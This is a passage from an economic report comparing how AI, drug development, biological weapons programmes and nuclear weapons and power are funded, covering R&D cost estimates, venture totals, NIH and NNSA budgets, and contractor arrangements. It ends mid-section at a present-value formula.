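A partnership can divide risk into stages, as venture rounds do. BioSpace's *Cell therapy investment grows* describes a deal between Johnson & Johnson and Sail Biomedicines, which is developing treatments that reprogramme immune cells inside the body. Johnson & Johnson paid $785 million upfront, including $465 million for shares. It will pay up to $140 million more if development reaches agreed milestones, and it can later buy the whole company for $2.58 billion. If the treatment fails, Johnson & Johnson loses its first payment but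 does not have to spend the $2.58 billion.

### What an approved drug costs

Estimates of the cost of developing one approved drug range from about $700 million to $2.6 billion. They differ mainly because researchers account differently for failed drugs, the years investors wait for a return, and a few very expensive projects.

Failures alone can triple the cost of trials per approved drug. At the success rates in the table, a company needs nearly 13 drugs in Phase 1, between 6 and 7 in Phase 2 and about 2 in Phase 3 to get one approval. If the three phases cost $5 million, $20 million and $100 million per drug, the successful drug's trials cost $125 million, but the company spends about $390 million on trials for each approval.

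*Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) gives the best-known estimate of the average cost of developing a new drug, $2.6 billion in 2013 dollars. It is based on confidential data on 106 drugs from ten companies. The companies spent only $1.4 billion of this. The other $1.2 billion is the cost of capital, the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up. The paper uses a rate of 10.5 percent a year, so $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million. At 5 percent, it would count as $163 million. The cost of capital is real to an investor, but comparisons between drug development and a government budget should leave it out because the budget records only the money spent.

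Estimates of the cost of developing a drug also depend on which drugs are included. In *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market*, Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public company accounts for 63 drugs and found a median of $985 million and a mean of $1.3 billion, including failures and the cost of capital. Their sample leans towards smaller companies, because large ones rarely report spending drug by drug. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy and colleagues (2025) estimated costs for 38 drugs from the size and length of their trials. Their mean was also $1.3 billion, but their median was $708 million, and leaving out two drugs cut the mean to $950 million.

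The consulting firm Deloitte estimates a mean cost of $2.2 billion per drug for 2024, based on the total research budgets of 20 large companies. The mean is a better guide than the median to what the industry must spend for each success, because it reflects the full cost of the expensive projects, but the median is better for judging the cost of a typical drug.

Development also takes a long time, with an average of 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval in the BIO analysis. S&P Global gives 2.5 to 4.5 years for the work before Phase 1, for a total of 13 to 15 years. COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year, but governments took on much of the financial risk.

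### How much venture investors provide

S&P Global counted $13.3 billion of venture investment in American biotechnology companies in 2025, in 237 rounds. That was 8 percent less money and 25 percent fewer rounds than in 2024. J.P. Morgan's worldwide total for 2025 was $30.5 billion, according to *US biotechs take lion’s share of $54.5B VC money raised since 2025* (Masson, 2026), and the bank expects about $33 billion in 2026.

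Totals for the first half of 2026 differ even more. BioPharma Dive counted $9.1 billion going to 68 companies. BioCentury's *Biotech drew more venture dollars in 1H26 as deal count stayed lean* (2026) counted 366 rounds, the 14 largest of which raised $6.1 billion, nearly a third of the total. That implies a total of about $19 billion, twice BioPharma Dive's figure.

| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Total |
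|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | American biotechnology companies | 2025 | $13.3 billion |
| J.P. Morgan | Biopharma companies worldwide | 2025 | $30.5 billion |
| BioPharma Dive | Companies backed by 26 active investors | First half of 2026 | $9.1 billion |
| BioCentury | Venture rounds with disclosed amounts | First half of 2026 | About $19 billion |

BioPharma Dive's total is low because it covers only companies backed by the 26 investment firms it follows. Geography explains only part of the gap between S&P Global's figure and J.P. Morgan's. J.P. Morgan found that American companies alone raised $37.2 billion over the seven quarters to September 2026, or about $21 billion a year, which is still far above S&P Global's figure. J.P. Morgan counts "biopharma", which probably includes drug companies that S&P Global does not class as biotechnology.

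Trackers also define venture capital differently. PitchBook counted Johnson & Johnson's deal with Sail as venture capital because Johnson & Johnson's investment arm took part, while another tracker might call it a partnership. The $465 million share purchase alone equals about a fifth of the $2.2 billion that PitchBook recorded for cell and gene therapy in the third quarter of 2026. These choices can change whether funding appears to rise or fall. PitchBook recorded a modest recovery in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding to experience 'continued, albeit disciplined' recovery in 2026*, while S&P Global recorded a fall.

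In every tracker's data, a few companies get much of the money. Rounds of at least $100 million provided 76 percent of the funding BioPharma Dive counted. The median round in BioCentury's much wider count was $23.7 million.

J.P. Morgan's figure for venture investment in biopharma is the best one to compare with AI investment because it covers the whole world. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025, about 11 times as much as venture investors put into biopharma. The four largest technology companies now spend more on capital investment in three weeks than biopharma start-ups are likely to raise in all of 2026.

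### Large companies and public budgets

Large drug companies spend far more on research than venture investors do. According to the data company IQVIA, the 15 largest spent $161 billion on research in 2023, nearly a quarter of their sales. Most of this money comes from selling existing drugs, so patients, insurers and public health systems ultimately provide it. A successful drug company can therefore fund research without new investors, much as the big technology companies first paid for their data centres.

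Some of the $161 billion went to buying other companies. Merck, an American drug maker, reported $30.5 billion of research spending in 2023, including more than $10 billion for its purchase of Prometheus Biosciences. In 2024, without a purchase of that size, it reported $17.9 billion. Prometheus's investors had already paid for its research, so adding Merck's figure to venture funding counts some of the same work twice.

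Congress rejected the Trump administration's proposed cuts to the NIH and gave it $47.2 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, according to The Scientist's *Facing the New Reality of NIH Funding* (2026). For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration proposed cutting the NIH's budget by $5 billion, to $41 billion, according to AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026). The proposed cut equals more than a third of the venture funding that S&P Global counted for American biotechnology in 2025.

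Both chambers of Congress have drafted bills that reject it. The House Appropriations Committee approved its version in June. AAMC's *House Subcommittee Advances FY 2027 HHS Spending Bill* lists $47.4 billion for the NIH itself and $1.5 billion for the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds riskier medical projects. Some summaries add the two and report almost $49 billion for the NIH.

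The Senate committee released its bill on 16 November. WWNR Radio's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects* reports $49 billion for the NIH, which probably includes ARPA-H. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* finds that most of the Senate's civilian research budgets stay close to their 2026 levels.

Neither bill had become law by late November. A temporary measure kept spending at the previous year's level until 11 December, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected another short extension into early 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that many would rather settle the budget after they take over.

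The Scientist reports that the NIH is moving to multi-year funding for most new grants, which means setting aside several years of a grant's cost at the start. A four-year project costing $500,000 a year would then take $2 million from the first year's budget instead of $500,000. The agency would owe less in later years, but during the change it can start fewer projects even if its budget holds steady. Ashwin Singhania of the accounting firm Ernst & Young told BioPharma Dive that cuts to basic research could affect the American drug industry as much as a decade later. Venture investors are unlikely to make up for such cuts while they too are moving away from early research.

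### AI money in biotechnology

Technology investors now fund some of the largest biotechnology rounds. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a London company owned by Alphabet that uses AI to design drugs, raised $2.1 billion in May. The venture firm Thrive Capital led the round, joined by Alphabet, the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX and a British government fund for AI. Only Altos Labs, which works on rejuvenating cells, has raised more in a single biotechnology round, with $3 billion in 2022.

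Isomorphic raised the money without announcing a drug candidate, when most investors wanted trial results. Its technology builds on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and whose developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Investors were paying for a method that might produce many drugs, much as investors in AI companies pay for models with many possible uses. The sum is very large for biotechnology but small for AI, where the four largest technology companies spent more than that on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

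AI-focused biotechnology companies raised seven of the 14 venture rounds above $200 million in the first half of 2026, although they accounted for less than a quarter of all financings, according to BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026). Isomorphic alone raised about a third of the money in those 14 rounds. Its £1.55 billion was about three-quarters of the £2.05 billion in venture capital that British biotechnology companies raised in the second quarter, according to European Biotechnology's *Isomorphic megadeal lifts UK biotech funding to five-year high* (2026).

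The trend continued in July, when Chai Discovery, which develops AI models for designing antibodies, raised $400 million from investors including OpenAI. But most AI biotechnology companies have not raised unusual sums. The consultant quoted by S&P Global estimates that start-ups using AI raise $80 million to $90 million on average, about twice as much as other start-ups, while BioCentury found that the median round was smaller for AI companies than for other biotechnology companies. A few very large rounds could explain the difference by raising the average.

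AI may shorten the early stages of drug development without making the later ones much cheaper. Insilico Medicine, a company based in China, claims to have cut the work before Phase 1 from several years to between 12 and 18 months. Trials still take about a decade, and most drugs that enter them fail. The investment will pay off fully only if drugs discovered with AI are also more likely to work in patients. There is little evidence of this yet, because none had got past Phase 2 by March 2026, according to the same consultant.

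### Biological weapons

Only governments have paid for large biological weapons programmes, and no government can now do so lawfully. The United States began its programme during the Second World War under George Merck, the president of the drug company Merck. The programme employed nearly 4,000 people at its wartime peak. President Richard Nixon ended the offensive work in 1969 and kept only defensive research. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and some scientists had warned that developing cheap weapons of mass destruction would mainly help poorer countries to copy them.

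The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It allows vaccines and other defences, which governments still buy, and has no inspectors to check that countries comply.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of research institutes and factories that officially made civilian medicines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the organisation in *Biohazard* (1999). By his account, Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people in the 1980s, and the whole Soviet programme, including military laboratories, employed about 60,000.

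The cost is much less certain. Alibek wrote that funding under Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, came to more than $1 billion by the end of the 1980s. If that covered five years, it was only about $3,300 a year for each of the 60,000 workers, including buildings and equipment. If it was a yearly sum, it was about $17,000 per worker. Either way, the programme cost far less than a similar one would have in the United States.

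Soviet wages were low, the state set prices, and the official exchange rate did not reflect what a rouble could buy, so a dollar total is a poor measure of the scale of the effort. Staff numbers are a better measure, but they also rely heavily on Alibek's account, and some Biopreparat employees did civilian work.

Under the treaty banning biological weapons, a company cannot legally develop one and sell it to an army, as defence companies do with missiles. Investors therefore cannot expect lawful sales, and a government that breaks the treaty has to hide its spending. As a result, public accounts can show how much countries spend on medicines and biological defence, but not whether any of them is paying for biological weapons.

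## Who pays for nuclear weapons and how much

Governments pay for every nuclear weapon. Companies and universities do much of the work under contract, and those that run the American weapons laboratories risk very little of their own money. Private capital matters more in the companies that build missiles and submarines, and in civil nuclear power, which uses some of the same fuel technology as weapons.

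### Where the Manhattan Project's money went

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The Manhattan Project used enriched uranium and plutonium. It had to manufacture both, because only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs, and plutonium barely occurs in nature. The project cost $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, according to Brookings, which breaks the total down by site.

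| Site or activity | What the money bought | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Uranium enrichment by gas diffusion | 512 | 27% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Uranium enrichment with magnets | 478 | 25% |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Uranium enrichment with heat | 16 | 1% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | Headquarters, utilities, a laboratory | 183 | 10% |
| Hanford | Plutonium production in reactors | 390 | 21% |
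| Special materials | Uranium, graphite, fluorine | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | 74 | 4% |
| Other research | Research and development elsewhere | 70 | 4% |
| Overhead | Government administration | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | A back-up for the graphite in Hanford's reactors | 27 | 1% |

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, estimates that about 80 percent of the project's money went to plants that produced fissile material. The three enrichment plants and Hanford account for 74 percent, and the headquarters and utilities at Oak Ridge bring the share to 82 percent. The Los Alamos laboratory accounted for only 4 percent.

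The official accounts list $1.38 billion, nearly three-quarters of the total, as "plant", which Wellerstein takes to mean construction and other one-off costs. Running the sites cost the remaining $508 million. He argues that the bomb was more a feat of industrial production than of research. He thinks Germany came nowhere near a bomb because it never reached the industrial stage, although its scientists were not far behind in the physics.

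The high cost of the plants makes the average cost per bomb misleading. Brookings divides the project's cost up to August 1945 by the four bombs it had produced and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. But the plants could keep producing material, so each additional bomb cost far less than the average. Wellerstein says nobody kept accounts that would show how much less.

The total also leaves out most of the cost of delivering the bombs. The Army Air Forces spent another $76 million in 1996 dollars, less than 0.5% of the project's cost, to adapt 46 B-29 bombers and train their crews. This was cheap because the military had already paid to develop the B-29 for conventional bombing.

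### How the law made weapons a state matter

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the production, ownership and use of fissile material under government control and barred private citizens and companies from owning it or making nuclear weapons. It created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission to run the programme and a committee of army and navy representatives to advise on bombs. An executive order transferred the government's fissile material, weapons and production plants to the commission on 31 December 1946, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

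The act also created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered the design of weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate power. Officials normally have to decide to classify a document, but Restricted Data was secret from the start unless the commission released it. In principle, the rule applied even to a private scientist who worked out a weapon design without government help.

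The 1946 act also ended patents on inventions useful only for nuclear weapons, so an inventor could not license a bomb design to competing manufacturers, as a university can with a drug discovery. Inventors could instead apply to the commission for compensation or an award.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* opened civil nuclear power to private companies. It recognised that atomic energy had peaceful as well as military uses, but made the common defence the "paramount objective". Companies could build and own reactors under licence, while the government kept ownership of the enriched uranium and plutonium in them. The Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act ended mandatory government ownership of these materials in 1964. Companies can now obtain licences to own them under the Code of Federal Regulations.

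Private ownership still depended on public support. In 1957 Congress limited what reactor owners had to pay after an accident and allowed the government to cover part of the damage. According to the U.S. Code, the policy is meant to protect the public and encourage the industry to develop. Without a limit on liability, a single severe accident could have cost a company more than all its reactors were worth.

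Neither law let companies make nuclear weapons for themselves. A company can work on warheads only for the government, although it can own a nuclear power station and sell the electricity to anyone.

### How contractors run the laboratories

The Manhattan Project relied on private organisations from the beginning. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford, Union Carbide operated K-25 and the University of California managed Los Alamos. DuPont asked for only $1 above its costs because it did not want the public to think it was profiting from the war.

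The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, now looks after the country's warheads. The government owns the NNSA's laboratories and factories, but contractors manage them and employ the staff. Honeywell, for example, runs Sandia National Laboratories and the Kansas City plant. A partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research organisation Battelle has run Los Alamos since 2018.

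NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, its budget request, says these contractors employ about 60,000 people, mostly at eight sites. The agency plans to have 1,992 federal staff to oversee them, about one for every 30 contractor employees.

The money reaches a laboratory in four steps:

1. Congress appropriates money for each group of weapons programmes.
2. The NNSA agrees a work plan with the contractor and releases funds to the site.
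3. The contractor uses those funds to pay wages, suppliers and construction costs.
4. The NNSA assesses the contractor's performance and pays it a fee, part of which usually depends on the result.

The contractor normally earns a fee of a few percent of the site's costs or less. Its main financial incentives are to earn a higher fee and keep the contract. It has little capital to lose because the government owns the buildings and pays the allowable costs, and it has no weapons to sell if it works faster than planned.

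Paying a contractor's costs suits work that nobody can price in advance, such as designing a new warhead, but the contractor gains little by saving money. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has asked the government's auditors to review how the NNSA rewards contractors for good performance.

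### What the nine nuclear-armed states spend

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) estimates that nine states spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026) reports that the United States accounted for 58 percent of this. The other figures in the table come from Le Poidevin's *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals, campaign group says* (2026), except the figure for the last group, which is the remainder.

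| Country | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 69.2 | +22% |
| China | 13.5 | +7% |
| Britain | 12.6 | +17% |
| Russia | 9.5 | +6% |
| France, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea | 14.0 | not given |
| Total | 118.8 | +19% |

The total was the highest since ICAN began its yearly count in 2020. The United States raised its spending by $12.4 billion, about two-thirds of the worldwide increase. But the nine states spent just a little over half as much in the year as Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft put into capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026.

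Dollar totals are a poor guide to the size of an arsenal. Britain spent more than Russia, although Russia has roughly 20 times as many warheads. Russian wages and prices are lower, and Britain is paying for a new class of missile submarines. Some governments publish very little about their nuclear weapons, so outsiders have to estimate much of the spending. ICAN campaigns against nuclear weapons, but its estimate of American spending is close to the official figure.

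### Why estimates for the United States differ

The Congressional Budget Office (2025), Congress's independent budget analyst, expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year on average. That is well above ICAN's figure of $69.2 billion for 2025. The table gives the office's breakdown in billions of dollars. Some totals are slightly off because of rounding.

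| Purpose | 2025 | 2025–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile submarines | 17.4 | 228 |
| Land-based missiles | 9.2 | 140 |
| Bombers | 5.7 | 65 |
| Other nuclear forces | 2.7 | 36 |
| Weapons laboratories and factories | 16.7 | 193 |
| Command, communications and early warning | 14.1 | 154 |
| Planned budgets | 65.9 | 817 |
| Allowance for cost overruns | none | 129 |
| Total | 65.9 | 946 |

Most of the difference comes from comparing a ten-year average with a single year. The planned budgets rise from $66 billion in 2025 to $91 billion in 2031, as the military replaces its submarines, missiles and bombers. The ten-year total used for the average also includes $129 billion for cost overruns, which the Congressional Budget Office estimates from how much similar programmes have exceeded their budgets.

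| Step from one estimate to the other | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office's average for 2025–2034 | 94.6 |
| Remove the allowance for cost overruns | −12.9 |
| Remove the effect of higher budgets after 2025 | −15.8 |
| Congressional Budget Office's figure for 2025 | 65.9 |
| Remaining difference | +3.3 |
| ICAN's figure for 2025 | 69.2 |

The last $3.3 billion may come from money that Congress added after the March 2024 budget request, which the Congressional Budget Office used for its estimate. ICAN published its estimate after the end of 2025. The two organisations may also have counted slightly different programmes. Either figure is reasonable for spending in 2025, but the $946 billion better measures what the United States will have to pay if it carries out its plans.

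Even that total could be too low. It leaves out a large cost increase that a recent review found in Sentinel, the programme to replace the land-based missiles, although the general allowance may cover part of that increase. It also leaves out the clean-up of old weapons factories. The Department of Energy's clean-up division received $8.6 billion for fiscal 2026, according to *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026).

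The ten-year estimate has risen by $190 billion, or 25 percent, since 2023. About a third of that, $65 billion, comes from moving the window forward by two years, which replaced two cheaper years with two more expensive ones. Higher planned budgets for the years both estimates cover added $93 billion, and a larger allowance for overruns added $33 billion.

The Department of Defense pays about 70 percent of the planned budgets, mainly for delivering and controlling the weapons. The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on fissile material instead. The United States stopped producing highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964 and weapons plutonium in the late 1980s. It now reuses material from its Cold War stockpile, but its missiles and submarines wear out and have to be replaced.

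Nuclear forces accounted for 7.4 percent of planned American defence spending in 2025, up from 3.9 percent in 2014. The Congressional Budget Office expects the share to peak at 9.1 percent in 2031.

### The 2027 weapons budget

The NNSA asked Congress for $32.8 billion for fiscal 2027, of which $27.4 billion was for weapons. The rest was for naval reactors, nonproliferation and federal salaries. The weapons request was 35 percent above the $20.4 billion in the regular budget for 2026. But the NNSA also received $3.9 billion for weapons from a tax and spending law passed in 2025, and planned to commit most of it in 2026. If that money is added to the 2026 total, the increase is 13 percent.

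| Weapons programme | 2026 regular budget ($ billion) | 2027 request ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Maintaining and modernising warheads | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Modernising production | 5.3 | 8.8 |
| Research, design and certification | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Buildings and operations | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Security, transport, computing and other costs | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Total | 20.4 | 27.4 |

About half of the proposed increase would go towards modernising production. The most expensive part is the capacity to make plutonium pits, the cores of warheads. Liang reports that the NNSA wants $4.9 billion for pits and related facilities, up from $3.4 billion. Congress has told the agency to develop the capacity to make 80 pits a year, and the NNSA hopes to do so as close to 2030 as possible.

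The NNSA is also working on seven warhead programmes. It requested $1.1 billion for the W93, a new submarine warhead, and $913 million for the W87-1, which will go on the Sentinel missile. It requested no new money for the W80-5, a warhead for a sea-launched cruise missile, because it still has some of the $2 billion that the 2025 law provided. A small budget request for a warhead therefore does not always mean that work on it has slowed.

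By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a weapons budget for fiscal 2027. Its committees had proposed very different amounts:

| Proposal or law | Weapons funding ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| NNSA request for 2027 | 27.4 |
| House Armed Services Committee | 27.6 |
| Senate Armed Services Committee | 27.0 |
| House Appropriations Committee | 22.1 |
| Enacted regular budget for 2026 | 20.4 |

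The armed services committees authorise programmes, but the appropriations committees provide the money, so the House Appropriations Committee's lower figure matters more than the armed services committees' support. The House Appropriations Committee pointed out that the NNSA had not yet committed $2.6 billion of its earlier weapons funding. Its proposal is 8 percent above the regular 2026 budget but 9 percent below the 2026 total, which includes an extra $3.9 billion.

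The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own bill on 12 November. Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA* reports that the bill would give the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) a larger total budget than the House committee's $27.1 billion. The full Senate had passed none of the year's spending bills by late November, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

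Under the temporary measure funding the government in the meantime, the NNSA receives weapons money at roughly its 2026 rate, about a quarter less than it requested. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House is preparing for an extension to 31 March. The White House has asked for exceptions, including more than $20 billion for submarines, some of which will carry nuclear missiles.

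### Shares and bonds of weapons contractors

Companies that build missiles, submarines and bombers depend more on private capital than the laboratory contractors do. Northrop Grumman is developing the Sentinel missile and the B-21 bomber, General Dynamics builds missile submarines, and Lockheed Martin makes the missiles those submarines carry. These companies have shareholders, issue bonds and own many of their factories. ICAN estimates that companies earned at least $38 billion from nuclear weapons work in 2025 and had contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars still to complete.

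That $38 billion in revenue comes from government budgets, so adding it to ICAN's total of $118.8 billion would count it twice. The revenue equals 32 percent of the total. The true share that went to companies may be higher because ICAN's revenue figure is a minimum, but the percentage is also inexact because companies' financial years may not match those of governments.

Investors' holdings are much larger than the companies' nuclear revenue. In February 2025, ICAN and the Dutch peace organisation PAX reported that 260 financial institutions held about $514 billion in shares and bonds of 24 companies involved in nuclear weapons. This figure covers stakes in whole companies, including Boeing and Airbus, which earn most of their money from other products. Investors also bought most of the shares from other investors, which gave the companies no new money.

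Governments carry most of the financial risk of developing these weapons because they usually pay for early development. Private investors can still lose money when a company agrees to a fixed price. Northrop Grumman recorded a loss of $477 million on the B-21 bomber in the first quarter of 2025 after production costs rose. But it had a customer before it started production, unlike a technology company that builds a data centre.

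### Reactors, enrichment and data centres

Private investors have become more interested in civil nuclear power, partly because data centres need a lot of electricity at all hours. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner, Constellation, had closed in 2019 for economic reasons. This was not the reactor damaged in the 1979 accident. Constellation estimated that the restart would cost $1.6 billion, and in November 2025 the Department of Energy agreed to lend $1 billion towards it.

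Companies developing new reactors have also raised money. TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, raised $650 million in June 2025 from investors including Nvidia's venture arm. X-energy, which Amazon had backed the year before, raised $700 million in November. In January 2026, Meta announced agreements with TerraPower, the reactor developer Oklo and the power company Vistra that could support up to 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2035. That is about the output of six large reactors, but much of it depends on plants that have not been built yet.

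These reactors will need enriched uranium, and several of the new designs use fuel that few companies outside Russia can supply. Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, with exceptions until the end of 2027. The only large commercial enrichment plant in the United States belongs to Urenco, a company owned by the British and Dutch governments and two German power companies.

The American government is therefore paying for new suppliers. In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion over ten years, with $900 million each going to General Matter, to a subsidiary of the American company Centrus Energy, and to a subsidiary of the French state-owned company Orano. General Matter's award was 18 times the $50 million it had announced from private investors in 2025. Centrus had raised more private money, selling about $800 million of convertible notes in August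 2025.

Enrichment companies need this support because a plant takes years to build and its customers may not exist yet. Reactor developers hesitate to order fuel that nobody makes, and investors hesitate to finance a plant without orders. Power contracts with technology companies make it more likely that developers will build the reactors. The government's award gives the enrichment companies a buyer before the reactors are built.

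### Which civil activities bear on weapons

Some civil nuclear activities help a country make a bomb much more than others. Enrichment and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, help most because they can produce fissile material.

| Civil activity | Connection with weapons |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Strong, because the same kind of centrifuge can produce fuel or weapons material |
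| Reprocessing used fuel | Strong, because it separates plutonium |
| Some research reactors | Can be strong, if they make plutonium or use highly enriched uranium |
| Ordinary power reactors | Weak, unless the country can also reprocess the fuel |
| Supplying electricity to data centres | Indirect, through demand for reactor fuel |

Ordinary reactor fuel is up to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons material is usually about 90 percent. Producing 5 percent material takes roughly 70 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent, because most of the effort goes into removing the large amount of unwanted uranium at the start. Producing fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, which several new reactors need, takes about 90 percent of the work. International inspectors therefore watch enrichment plants closely, even privately owned ones.

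India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Ordinary power reactors also produce plutonium, but it stays inside highly radioactive used fuel unless someone reprocesses the fuel. Since 1982, American law has barred making weapons with plutonium from licensed civil reactors.

That ban does not cover tritium, a form of hydrogen that makes warheads more powerful. About half of it decays every 12 years, so the government has to keep replacing it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, produces tritium for the NNSA in two reactors that also supply electricity to homes and businesses.

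The reactors that make tritium for U.S. warheads must use uranium that is not restricted to peaceful purposes. Urenco's technology comes with that restriction, so the United States cannot fuel these reactors with uranium from Urenco's New Mexico plant. The NNSA is developing its own centrifuges, and in 2025 it gave the nuclear manufacturer BWXT a $1.5 billion contract to set up a pilot enrichment plant. The House and Senate armed services committees have asked the agency how it plans to buy American uranium free of foreign restrictions.

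A new American-owned enrichment company could supply both civilian reactors and the weapons programme. If technology companies' demand for electricity makes such a company profitable, the NNSA may be able to buy uranium from it without paying for a whole plant. The technology companies' purchases could therefore lower the cost of supplying the weapons programme, although the companies would not be funding warheads.

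## Why investors fund some dual-use technologies and leave others to the state

Private investors fund a technology when they expect to sell something lawfully, keep enough of the proceeds, and get their money back soon enough. AI products meet these conditions better than most new medicines, and nuclear weapons fail the first one. A broad market, a fairly predictable return on extra spending, and the fear of losing customers to a rival also help explain why AI attracts so much more money than biotechnology.

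| Condition | AI | New medicines | Civil nuclear power | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful buyer other than the state | Businesses and consumers | Patients and insurers | Power companies and their customers | None |
| Ability to keep the returns | Uncertain | Strong while a patent lasts | Moderate | None for a private owner |
| Time before revenue | Months to a few years | Usually more than ten years | Often ten years or more | No sales revenue |
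| Breadth of the market | Most industries | A few diseases per drug | Mainly electricity | One government |
| What more money buys | Fairly steady improvement | More attempts, most of which fail | More capacity, often over budget | More material and weapons |
| Threat from rival companies | Strong | Strong once patents expire | Weak | Weak |

### A lawful buyer

*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the American security policy think tank CNAS, lists four markets for AI: businesses, consumers, governments and the developer's own operations, such as better ad targeting. An AI company that loses a government contract can still earn money from the other three. Drug companies also have many customers, although public health services are among the largest. Nobody can lawfully buy a biological weapon, and a company that designs a nuclear warhead can sell it only to its own government.

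Companies sometimes risk their own money on a product that only the state wants. Charles Hitch, an economist at RAND, described such a case in a comment printed with *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962). Before the Second World War, the US Army Air Corps held competitions for new combat aircraft. Each company built one to three prototypes at its own expense, and only the winner got a production contract. By the time Hitch was writing, a new aircraft or missile cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion to develop. He thought no aircraft company could take that risk, and the government paid for development instead.

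Arrow described the contracts that replaced the competitions as a form of insurance. The government pays the contractor's costs plus a fee because it can bear a large loss more easily than a company can. But contractors then have less reason to save money, including those that run the American weapons laboratories.

A single customer also has a bargaining advantage. Once a company has built a plant that can only make warhead parts, the government can offer a price that barely covers running costs, because the company has nobody else to supply. A data-centre owner offered such a price could rent its computers to someone else.

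### Keeping the returns

Appropriability is the degree to which those who fund an innovation can keep the returns from it. Arrow argued that markets underinvest in invention because it is risky, because inventors can keep only part of its value, and because knowledge can be used repeatedly once it exists. Knowledge is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what an idea is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it for free.

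Patents solve only part of this problem. In one of Arrow's examples, a researcher runs costly tests and discovers that a certain metal resists heat. Other researchers then use the discovery to choose chemically related metals to test, but the first researcher couldn't charge them for every such use under any workable patent system. The problem is worst in basic research, whose results mostly serve as a starting point for other research. Richard Nelson had similarly argued in 1959 that society gains more from basic research than whoever pays for it, so private companies will do too little of it.

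This fits the division of labour in medicine. A patent can cover a particular molecule, and a competitor that wants to sell a different one has to run its own trials. A discovery about how a disease works is much harder to own. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that for-profit companies develop virtually all modern drugs but rely heavily on publicly funded research.

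AI developers have weaker legal protection. They can hide a model's inner workings from customers by keeping it on their own servers and selling access, but employees take what they know to their next job, which Arrow named as one of the ways knowledge spreads. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of public support for computing, makes the general point that innovators need some exclusive control over an idea to profit from it. AI companies get much of that control from secrecy and from being first. Investors in data centres are less exposed to copying, because rivals cannot copy buildings and chips as they can ideas.

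Nuclear technology is easier to keep from others than an AI model is. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) observe that a chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can control, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can copy it again. But this control is worth little to an investor who cannot legally sell the product, and American law reserves nuclear weapons for the state.

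### The delay and odds before revenue

An investor compares a future payment with what the same money could earn elsewhere. At 10 percent a year, $1 grows to $2.59 in ten years, so a certain payment of $2.59 ten years from now is worth $1 today. If the payment is uncertain, the investor also multiplies it by the chance of receiving it:

present value = probability × payment / (1 + discount rate)^years

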